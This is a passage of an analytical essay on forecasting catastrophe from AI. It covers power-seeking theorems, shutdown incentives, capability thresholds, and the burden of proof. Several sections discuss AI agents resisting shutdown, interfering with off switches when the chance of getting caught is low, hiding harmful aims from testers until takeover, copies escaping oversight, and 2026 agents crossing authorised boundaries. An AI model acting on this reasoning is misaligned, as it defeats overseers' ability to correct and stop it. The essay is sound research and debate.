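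A state is available for the swap only if the agent can return to it and reach it soon enough. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but collects the reward for another state on every visit. If it needs d steps to reach a state where it can then stay, its discounted number of visits is

γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ),

and the swap works if this exceeds 1. With γ = 0.8, the state has to be within 8 steps. With γ = 0.99, it can be up to 459 steps away, so a more patient agent usually has more alternatives to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no rewards are negative, since an agent facing only penalties might shut down to stop collecting them.

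Krakovna and Kramar's example of an unintended goal is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. This supports the claim that an agent can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from what the developers wanted. But it also counts against the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. If the agent had valued the new states at random, it would have had no reason to favour the end of the level. It seems instead to have carried over something that had always worked in training. Krakovna and Kramar include the random choice among the assumptions they hope others will relax or investigate.

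Turner came to doubt that theorems about optimal policies reveal much about trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the original result, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and this needn't produce a network that pursues reward. A network rewarded for finishing mazes, for example, might learn habits that get it through mazes without acquiring anything like a goal of collecting reward. He thought his later work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically.

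A year earlier, Turner (2022) had drawn a much stronger conclusion in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that because most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That doesn't follow from the theorems alone. Even if agents with most possible goals would resist correction, the probability that a trained agent would do so depends on which goals training is likely to produce.

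### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers what we could predict about an agent if we knew almost nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, and he draws its utilities from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

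Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. This favours survival, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. But most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between two abilities. The first would let it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second would let it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

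| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to raise the chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is choosing. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

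The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power suits every possible goal equally well, and because expected utility changes continuously with the available options, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Here a fact about the ideal does carry over to systems close to it. How close they need to be depends on the risks of seeking power and on how well the agent would do without it.

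Tarsney expects instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same things useful, to be more predictive if AI agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may predict very little if their world is like today's, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and seeking power has serious drawbacks. Someone who forecasts a takeover on this basis therefore needs separate evidence that AI agents will have such a chance. The claim that they will is a version of the reach premise.

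### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Money, for example, is useful for almost any human goal, but most people get it by working rather than by robbing banks, and very few try to rule the world.

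Thorstad calls his first objection "premise shifting". The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not trying to disempower people. If a system were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying. The theorem's definition of power doesn't explain the attempt, because an agent might want to be better able to achieve a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Seeking more options might not lead it to disempower people either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

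Tarsney offers a partial answer. One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever toppings another suggests, each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power usually limits another's. This makes some conflict likely, though it doesn't show that the conflict would be catastrophic, since two drivers competing for a parking space also limit each other's power.

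Thorstad's objection about "threat durability" is that designers might be able to remove the danger easily. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. It can move between these states but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the agent could settle in A, B or C instead. If all 13 rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the best state has a 10 in 13 chance, or about 77%, of being in Dreamland. The same kind of count that showed three quarters of agents avoiding shutdown now shows more than three quarters choosing Dreamland. With a hundred states in Dreamland, the figure would be 97%.

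A defender who accepts this conclusion has to admit that the threat has an easy fix. The more plausible reply is that a sophisticated agent would see the ten states as much the same and value them alike. If all ten have the same reward, Dreamland is best in only one case in four, as shutdown was. But then the result depends on how similar the agent finds the states, which depends on its goals, and the count was meant to avoid assumptions about goals.

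A defender can still argue that the fix wouldn't work, because an agent outside Dreamland could probably count sheep too, by running the same harmless processes on its own. It would then have 13 states available outside Dreamland and 10 inside, and would stay out in 13 cases out of 23, or about 57%. This is a good answer to the practical proposal, but it doesn't solve the deeper problem that the result depends on which states the modeller decides to count separately.

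Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do, which he calls "motivational inertness". In his example, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become a robber. He then adds the options of blackmailing and murdering her. Three quarters of the possible rearrangements now make some crime the best option, the same proportion as in the shutdown example, but the added options barely raise the chance that he commits a crime.

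He thinks an AI that learns even moderately well from imperfect training data could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. To support the idea that language models understand such things, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. That is some evidence of moral understanding, but Turner had already given the standard reply in his dissertation, that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it really controlled a laboratory.

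The objection about rearrangements shows that "three quarters of possible goals" doesn't mean "a 75% chance". It leaves open whether the real chance is low, because that depends on how well training works. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

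### An argument that doesn't count goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a defence that doesn't rely on counting goals. If an agent needs a week to build a bridge and someone switches it off on Wednesday, it won't finish the bridge. The same is true of any goal that takes time. So an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in letting people correct it would benefit from reducing the chance that they switch it off. This holds however many sheep-counting states are added to Dreamland and however many ways there are to rearrange the agent's values.

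This seems to me a better argument than the count, though it establishes less than a forecast needs. Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. Suppose an agent that leaves its off switch alone has a 5% chance of being switched off and otherwise finishes its task. Interfering with the switch would remove that risk, but the agent fails if its overseers catch it, so interfering helps only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. An agent that would be caught half the time has a reason to leave the switch alone, while a more capable agent with the same goal and a 1% chance of getting caught has a reason to interfere. So the danger threshold depends on how good the monitoring is as well as on the agent's ability.

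Clark also says the incentive disappears when an agent is uncertain what its goal should be and people are reasonably good at correcting it. The agent then has a reason to keep the off switch working, since it would learn something from people using it. A goal of caring about human welfare rules out killing people, but Clark argues that it may not stop an agent from making people less likely to use the switch, because that needn't hurt anyone.

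### What a shutdown experiment can test

According to Clark, it is an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss. An experimenter could give a language model a task, announce partway through that the model is about to be switched off, and record whether it interferes with the shutdown. If it did so in 30 runs out of 100, that would show that a real system sometimes resists shutdown under those conditions, but not why. The model might be protecting its goal, or it might have treated the instruction to finish the task as more important than the announcement.

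Changing the instructions would help separate these explanations. If the model stopped interfering once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, confusion about priorities would be a likely cause of the earlier interference. The experimenter could also tell the model that another copy would complete the task. On Clark's account, this should weaken the incentive, since the goal no longer depends on the model staying on. If the model kept interfering, that would suggest that it valued staying on for some other reason, or that it had learned a habit of removing obstacles.

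A hundred runs of one model provide evidence about one trained system. They don't test Turner and colleagues' theorem, which is a mathematical result about the proportion of possible goals for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. To test whether that proportion is a good guide to training, researchers would need to train many agents separately, with different rewards, and then vary the number of alternatives to shutdown in a new situation. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions held, at least half the agents with a preference either way should avoid shutdown when there is one alternative, three quarters when there are three, and nine tenths when there are nine. If the results fell clearly short of these figures, at least one assumption would be wrong, and the first to suspect would be that goals are chosen at random.

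## How much capability a danger requires

An agent that would resist shutdown is a threat only if it can succeed, which depends on who is trying to stop it as well as on its own ability. The level of capability needed for danger therefore varies with the kind of harm, the number of copies running, the access people give them and the defences they face.

### What moves the threshold

Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps, such as finding an unpatched server or obtaining a password, and that an attack fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the whole attack with probability p²⁰. If N copies try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is

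1 − (1 − p²⁰)^N.

The table shows how reliable the system must be at each step for this chance to reach 50%. In the last column, the company has added defences that double the number of steps.

| Copies that try | Reliability needed against 20 steps | Reliability needed against 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 69.5% | 83.4% |

A system that fails at nearly a third of the steps is far from ideal, but a thousand copies of it have an even chance of getting into the less protected network. They would almost certainly fail to get into the better protected one. Running many copies also helps less if they all make the same mistakes, or if staff notice the first failed attempt and disconnect the network.

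More serious harms do not always take more skill. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay that supports a halt to frontier AI development, describes two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping and the region ran short of fuel. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but the pipeline attack caused far more public alarm. The criminals needed little skill to cause a fuel shortage because the company's own response did most of the damage.

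Access also affects how much capability a danger requires. A model that can only answer questions needs a person to carry out its plans, so the threshold depends partly on that person's skill. If the same model can run programs and spend money, it may need no help. Filters that block dangerous requests raise the threshold for ordinary users, but not for a thief who has copied the model and removed the filters.

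A system can therefore be far from the ideal and still be dangerous. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds. A poker player can beat everyone else at the table without knowing the next card.

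Superhuman skill can also fall short of the threshold for danger. A system might find software flaws faster than any human expert and still be unable to break into a hospital, because the hospital's suppliers had used the same system a month earlier to find and fix the flaws.

### A threat from numbers

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, and argue that the threat does not require superintelligence. They imagine that AI companies build systems of roughly human ability in the next few decades, and that people put millions of them in control of weapons systems and large parts of the economy. Strategic competition between people and these systems could then destroy humanity. They call this route "supernumerosity".

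The argument needs some reason to expect conflict, and the paper gives several. Companies already have conflicting interests, and each will want AI workers that promote its own success. AI systems need physical resources that people want for other purposes. People will also try to keep control of the systems, and the systems may resist, whatever their final goals are.

The point about companies is the weakest. An AI that works for one airline has at least as much reason to oppose a rival airline's AI as to oppose people, so millions of loyal workers would not all be on the same side. The points about resources and control apply to AI systems generally, and copies of a single model might find it easier to cooperate than people do. But someone who uses the argument to forecast a catastrophe also has to explain why people would give AI systems access to the weapons, because without it a system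 with human-level ability is in much the same position as a human office worker.

Having many copies of a model also makes an escape attempt harder to keep secret. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes this point in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Even if every copy correctly calculates that trying to escape is worthwhile, people may catch some of them. If 300 copies try and each has a 1% chance of getting caught, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be. That would be a warning, unless the copies that got away had already done irreversible damage.

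This argument has a lower threshold partly because Cappelen and colleagues define the harm broadly. They include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and consider a period of a few thousand years. A forecast of literal extinction this century would need more support.

Still, the argument starts with finite systems, so it doesn't need to show that an ideal system's danger carries over to real ones, which is a gap in the case from perfect prediction. Proving that superintelligence is impossible would not refute it. Its defenders must instead support the reach premise, which now has to cover how many systems people will run and what they will let those systems control.

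### Whether milder dangers come first

Sempere thinks that dangers expected in the long run may appear earlier in a limited and less dangerous form, so people might be able to correct them while the damage is still small. Barak argues for this more fully. He expects AI to improve continuously and unevenly, passing human ability at different tasks at different times, and he expects defenders and safety researchers to have better AI too. He also expects any tendency to pursue harmful goals in secret to change gradually from one model to the next, so that people would see it in the real world well before a system could take over. He thinks a model is unlikely to care only about taking over the world, identify with models that don't exist yet, and wait for them to act.

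Barak thinks that developers could fail to fix the problems, but that they would fail many times, with growing damage, before a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into a "Before" period, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, and an "After" period, when they could if they preferred to. Developers can test their methods safely only Before, but the methods have to work After, and there will be no second attempt if they don't.

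Their case has four premises:

1. AI will at some point be able to defeat humanity if it tries.
2. Having a real opportunity to do so may change how a system behaves.
3. Developers can't reproduce that opportunity in a test.
4. A failure at that point would be irreversible.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving an AI the power to take over to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could remove him. You would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI the developers fooled would be weaker than the one they were worried about.

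The premise about opportunity is the most open to doubt. A commenter on Barak's essay observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Showing that two situations differ doesn't show that the difference matters. Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics as a counterexample. It passed a huge number of tests, with only small anomalies to hint at trouble, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, yet it fails at speeds close to that of light. This shows that a long record of success can mislead people about new conditions, but not how often it does, and Newton's mechanics also worked in a great many new conditions.

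Barak responded to the story about Bob by saying there would be many generations of Bobs. Some would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and one might become the mayor of a town. For the story to end badly without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

Gradual progress alone doesn't settle the dispute. Another commenter imagined an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it thinks the chance has reached 23%. It would act on day 23. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by 5 points, so that it acts on day 18. The company would then get its warning, but with an 18% chance that the takeover succeeds. Barak objected that the example assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. He argued that if there were many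 copies from several companies, people might detect some of the attempts.

Another comment identifies what may be the central disagreement, which is whether AI systems will be able to hide their aims reliably before they are able to take over. If reliable hiding comes first and takeover requires much more ability, researchers can study deceptive systems only until hiding becomes reliable, but their methods have to keep working up to the level where takeover is possible. If hiding is harder than taking over, some failures should be visible first.

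As an invented example, suppose systems begin to pursue harmful aims at an ability of 10, can hide them at 80 and can take over at 1,000. If ability doubles every six months, people will see failures for 18 months. Tests will then show no failures for about 22 months, until the systems can take over, and people may think they have solved the problem.

Counting incidents therefore can't decide between the two views. Both allow for early failures, and a fall in the number of failures could mean that systems have become safer or that they have become better at hiding. A more informative test would be to apply a safety method that worked on one generation of models to the next without adjusting it. If the method kept working across large gains in ability, that would support Barak's claim that lessons carry over. Researchers could also train a model to have a hidden aim and ask a separate team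 to find it. If such teams did worse as models became more capable, while results on routine tests improved, Yudkowsky and Soares's worry would become more plausible.

Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change their minds. One commenter suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tests within a model's abilities, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. But even this, the commenter added, probably wouldn't change their overall view. If no result from a weaker system could count in favour of safety, the position rests entirely on theory, so Barak's complaint is fair. But he faces a similar question about which early successes would justify confidence in a system that could take over.

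### Whether people would act on a warning

Early, milder harm helps only if people respond to it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be further warnings but doubt that people would use them well. They contrast AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually can't find the cause inside the model, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

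They also don't expect the damage to rise in proportion to an AI's ability. In their comparison, primates a tenth of the way to becoming human didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. People might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI, for example that the world needs better AI to defend against terrorists.

Cappelen and colleagues consider which accidents might lead to a ban on more powerful AI. Larger accidents are more likely to persuade people but less likely to happen. The AI's role would also have to be clear, and the problem would have to look hard to fix with a small adjustment. They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, but also car accidents, which kill over a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars.

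An AI-assisted pandemic would be a poor warning by these standards, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. Investigators might never establish that AI was involved, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. People might also want more AI to help develop treatments.

These are good reasons to doubt that a warning would lead to a ban, but a company that withdraws a model or a hospital that repairs its network can also reduce the danger. Sempere's expectation about when harm appears could be correct even if governments responded badly, so evidence about politics shouldn't count against it.

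### What a biology trial found

Few experiments have measured how much AI helps people with a dangerous task in the physical world. The largest public trial in biology is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

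Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but with so few successes it is weak evidence against one. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with language models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

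Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

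*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets where they were compared. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

The two studies differ in more than the setting, but together they suggest that the capability threshold for useful help is lower for problems on a screen than for work at a laboratory bench. They also suggest that this threshold could fall without any change in the models, if users learned to ask better questions or companies built tools that needed less skill. Hong and colleagues' trial therefore shows only that mid-2025 models had at most a moderate effect on whether novices working alone over eight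 weeks completed this workflow. It doesn't show where the threshold is for trained biologists, teams or later models.

The trial provides even less evidence about extinction. To cause a pandemic, an attacker would have to choose or design a dangerous pathogen, produce it, release it and overcome the public health response, and killing everyone would be harder still. An AI that made one of these stages much easier might leave the others as hard as before.

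### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence suggests that computer attacks require less capability. In 2025 Anthropic partially disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent did most of the work by itself. Attackers also used AI coding agents in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* cites both cases. They show that AI available at the time could help people steal data from real organisations, given the access those people had and the organisations' defences.

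In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested how often models could complete attacks on networks and found that the rate rose from one model to the next. This is better evidence of a trend than a list of successful crimes, because criminals who succeed may have chosen unusually weak targets. But attacking a real network might require more capability than attacking the test network, because its staff respond to intruders, or less, because nobody has updated its software for years.

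In several incidents in 2026, AI companies' own agents also acted on outside organisations' systems without authority. Some agents could already cross boundaries that their developers expected them to respect, and the developers' safeguards did not always stop them. These incidents are also examples of harm appearing in a limited form, as Sempere expected. But an agent may cross a boundary to complete an assigned task, without having any long-term aim of its own. And a list of known incidents can't rule out Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about systems that hide successfully.

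None of this shows how much capability extinction would require. Higher completion rates on a test network support only the claim that attackers can get in. Breaking into a network can be one stage of a larger attack, but the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 lasted only a few hours. Anyone claiming that network attacks could cause extinction would have to show that attackers could do lasting damage to many essential systems at once, that people couldn't repair them, and that the survivors couldn't live without them.

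### From present harmlessness to later safety

Nor will AI necessarily remain safe because current systems have done little harm. Even if today's best systems are below a threshold, they may be close to it or improving quickly. In the 20-step attack, for example, a model with a 60% chance of succeeding at each step completes about one attack in 27,000, so someone who ran a thousand tests would probably see no successes. At 80% per step it completes about one in 87, and at 95% more than one in three. Raising the per-step rate from 60% to 95%, an increase of little more than half, therefore raises the rate of completed attacks almost ten-thousandfold.

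Treating the safety of present systems as proof that the next ones will be safe is similar to the error in the argument from the ideal, which treats the danger of a system with unlimited ability as proof that the next ones will be dangerous. Someone forecasting safety would need to estimate how far present ability is from the threshold and show that ability will stop short of it or that defences will improve fast enough. A forecaster who cites the biology trial, for example, would have to explain why models released since mid-2025 can't help with the tasks that most of its participants failed.

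## Who bears the burden of proof

People who forecast a catastrophe from AI and people who forecast safety both need evidence, and often neither side has enough. Each side then tends to say that the other has the burden of proof. A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons for a claim, together with a rule for what follows if nobody gives them. Cargile writes in *On the Burden of Proof* that the phrase originally referred to something a judge determined in a legal proceeding. Disputes about AI have no judge, so the two sides can disagree about who has to prove what as well as about the facts.

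### Three burdens

Suppose Anna tells a city council that a company's new AI model could help an amateur shut down the city's water supply, and Ben replies that the burden of proof is on her. He might mean that she made the claim, so she should give reasons for it. This is a dialectical burden, a duty that comes from taking part in an argument. He might mean that the claim was improbable to begin with, so she needs strong evidence. This is an evidential burden, and its size depends on the claim's prior probability. Or he might mean that the council should allow the model unless Anna proves her case, because a needless restriction would be worse than a needless risk. This is a practical burden, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

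These burdens can fall on different people. If Anna's claim is improbable but a week's delay would do very little harm, she still has to give the council reasons, and her evidence still has to overcome the low prior, but the council could reasonably make the company wait.

The dialectical burden follows the maxim "He who asserts must prove", which *Burden of Proof* (Walton 1988) discusses at length. Ben has nothing to prove if he only doubts Anna's claim, but if he says that the model is safe, he must prove that. People can also make claims without seeming to. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why her constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cuts, and the minister answers that the government is doing its best. By not challenging the description, the minister has accepted it. Someone who asks a company how it will stop its model from trying to escape has similarly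 assumed that the model will try.

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that in most reasoned discussion the burden is not one-sided, and everyone has to give reasons for what they claim. This applies to sceptics about AI risk, who often make claims of their own. Some of them say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, partly by attracting investment to AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this out as a formal argument and reply that there is no evidence that the talk caused the investment. The success of ChatGPT could explain both. Since the critics claimed that one caused the other, they needed to provide the evidence.

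Heck (2017) suggests that when philosophers argue about who has the burden of proof, they are usually arguing about which view is more plausible beforehand. This is the evidential burden, and people disagree about where it falls for AI. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that ruin follows from five simple claims, including that AI keeps getting better and that nobody knows how to align it. It concludes that safety is the extraordinary claim. A commenter replied that everyone thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so nobody would find their own claims extraordinary by that test.

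Thorstad, whose objections to the power-seeking theorems came up earlier, puts the burden of proof on those who claim that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. He thinks this is a very strong claim, and that strong claims need strong arguments. This is right if a strong claim is one that rules out a lot. "AI will permanently disempower everyone" can't be more probable than "AI will seriously harm someone", because disempowering everyone would include seriously harming someone. But "AI will cause no catastrophe in the next thousand years" also rules out a lot, so anyone who asserts it needs a strong argument too.

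The practical burden concerns what to do rather than what to believe. In Walton's example, a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, although he has no evidence that it is. Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed rules of this kind in *On Presumption* (1983). Under a presumption, people should proceed as if something were true until they have sufficient reason to think otherwise, but they don't have to believe it. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) similarly describes legal presumptions as practical instructions. For example, a court may presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead, which lets the family settle the estate. If the person turns up alive, the presumption lapses.

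Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, doubts that a general rule can be found. He considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by people's degree of belief and by consequences, and concludes that none helps resolve philosophy's classic disputes. These rules are also hard to apply to AI. "AI will destroy us" and "we will survive AI" are both assertions, people have very different priors, and they disagree about how much harm a pause would do. Separating the burdens won't settle such a dispute, but it can show Anna and Ben whether they disagree about the model or only about how much risk the city should accept.

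### How courts divide the burden

Lawyers split the burden of proof into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make an issue worth considering. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. In an English assault trial, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the other man attack first. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it wasn't self-defence.

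This split would suit AI regulation, because the company that built a model usually knows far more about it than anyone else. A regulator could require the company to produce its test results, but would still have to prove the model dangerous before withdrawing it. Under some proposals, the company also bears the burden of persuasion, which it would meet with a structured argument known as a safety case.

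Courts also vary the standard of proof, or how strong the reasons must be. In American law, Walton lists a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts use the last because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A preponderance is usually taken to mean a probability above 50%, but then a plaintiff can prove each part of her claim even when the whole claim is more likely false than true. Suppose she has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury, and each point independently has a probability of 70%. The probability that both are true is only 49%.

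Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, avoids the puzzle by comparing the probability of the plaintiff's story with that of each rival story instead of with 50%. The plaintiff's story, that the driver was careless and caused her injury, has a probability of 49%. The rival stories are that he was careless but didn't cause the injury (21%), that he caused it without being careless (21%), and that he neither was careless nor caused it (9%). The plaintiff wins because her story is more probable than any single rival.

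The same defence does not suit many-step arguments about AI. In the earlier illustration, the argument from idealised capability had four premises with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, which made its conclusion about 30% likely. The most probable single way for it to go wrong was at the reach premise, with a probability of about 22%. A court that compared whole stories would therefore find for the argument, although it is probably wrong. This may be a sensible rule for courts, which have to pick a winner, but a forecaster can report the 30% probability instead.

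The purpose of a decision can also change how much proof it should require. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong evidence should be before a court imposes liability, if the aim is to maximise social welfare. He finds a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and discouraging harmless ones, and says the factors that determine the best standard have almost nothing to do with those behind the traditional standards. If a regulator fined AI companies on weak evidence, it would deter some reckless releases, but the maker of a harmless medical chatbot might also decide not to launch it. The best standard depends on how common each kind of company is and how strongly each reacts to the risk of a fine. A judge can't learn either of these from the evidence against one defendant.

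### The argument from ignorance

"Nobody has shown that this model is dangerous, so it is safe" and "nobody has shown that it is safe, so it is dangerous" are both arguments from ignorance, which textbooks usually treat as a fallacy. Walton thinks such arguments are sometimes reasonable. In one of his examples, a woman sues a dry cleaner for losing her dress, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the woman had the burden of proving that she had left the dress there.

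The judge's ruling settles who pays, but it doesn't show where the dress is. In another of Walton's examples, the FBI thoroughly investigates whether a man called Bob is a Soviet spy and finds nothing. Here the lack of evidence is some evidence that Bob isn't a spy, because a thorough investigation would probably have found signs of spying if there were any.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat such arguments as a matter of probability. Some are perfectly good, and they regard the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and testers look for it and find nothing. If their tests would have found the ability 90% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to 9%. If the tests would have found it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, and the testers have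 learned almost nothing. (Both figures assume that the tests never find an ability that isn't there.)

The same reasoning weakens the argument that a model is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, even if it is, so the absence of a proof is very little evidence of danger. It may still justify caution, as it does with Larry's gun, but that depends on the consequences of being cautious or not.

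### Acting on a claim that is probably false

A calculation shows how the evidential and practical burdens can differ. Suppose only one in every thousand past warnings like Anna's about the city's water supply was correct, so the council starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Anna then reports that the model has passed a test. A model with the dangerous ability would pass 80% of the time and a model without it 4% of the time, so the result is 20 times more likely if she is right.

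To update on evidence like this, multiply the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/999) × 20 = 20/999.

Odds of 20 to 999 are a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. Anna's evidence has made her claim almost 20 times as probable, but it is still probably false, and Ben is right not to believe it.

The council also has to decide what to do. Let p be the probability of the harm, H its cost and C the cost of a precaution that removes a fraction e of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if

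e × p × H > C.

Suppose the harm would cost £1 billion and would be certain to happen if Anna's claim were true. The city could prevent it completely by installing manual controls for £10 million, one hundredth of the cost of the harm. Before the test, the expected loss was £1 million, so the controls weren't worth buying. After the test, the expected loss is nearly £20 million, so they are. If the controls worked only half the time, they would on average save slightly less than they cost.

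With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the evidence Anna needs depends on what she is trying to justify:

| What she wants to justify | Probability needed | How many times likelier the evidence must be if she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the controls | 1% | 10 |
| Thinking her claim more likely true than false | 50% | 999 |
| Being 95% sure | 95% | about 19,000 |

This is why "you haven't proved it" can be true and still be a poor reply to a proposed precaution. The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started at 1 in 10 would now think Anna's claim 69% likely, while someone who started at 1 in a million would put it at about 0.002% and the expected loss at £20,000. The first person and the council would both buy the controls, even though they disagree about whether the claim is probably true. The second person would not, and Anna would have to argue about the prior to persuade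 them, for instance about whether earlier warnings are a fair comparison for a new kind of technology.

### Unlimited harm

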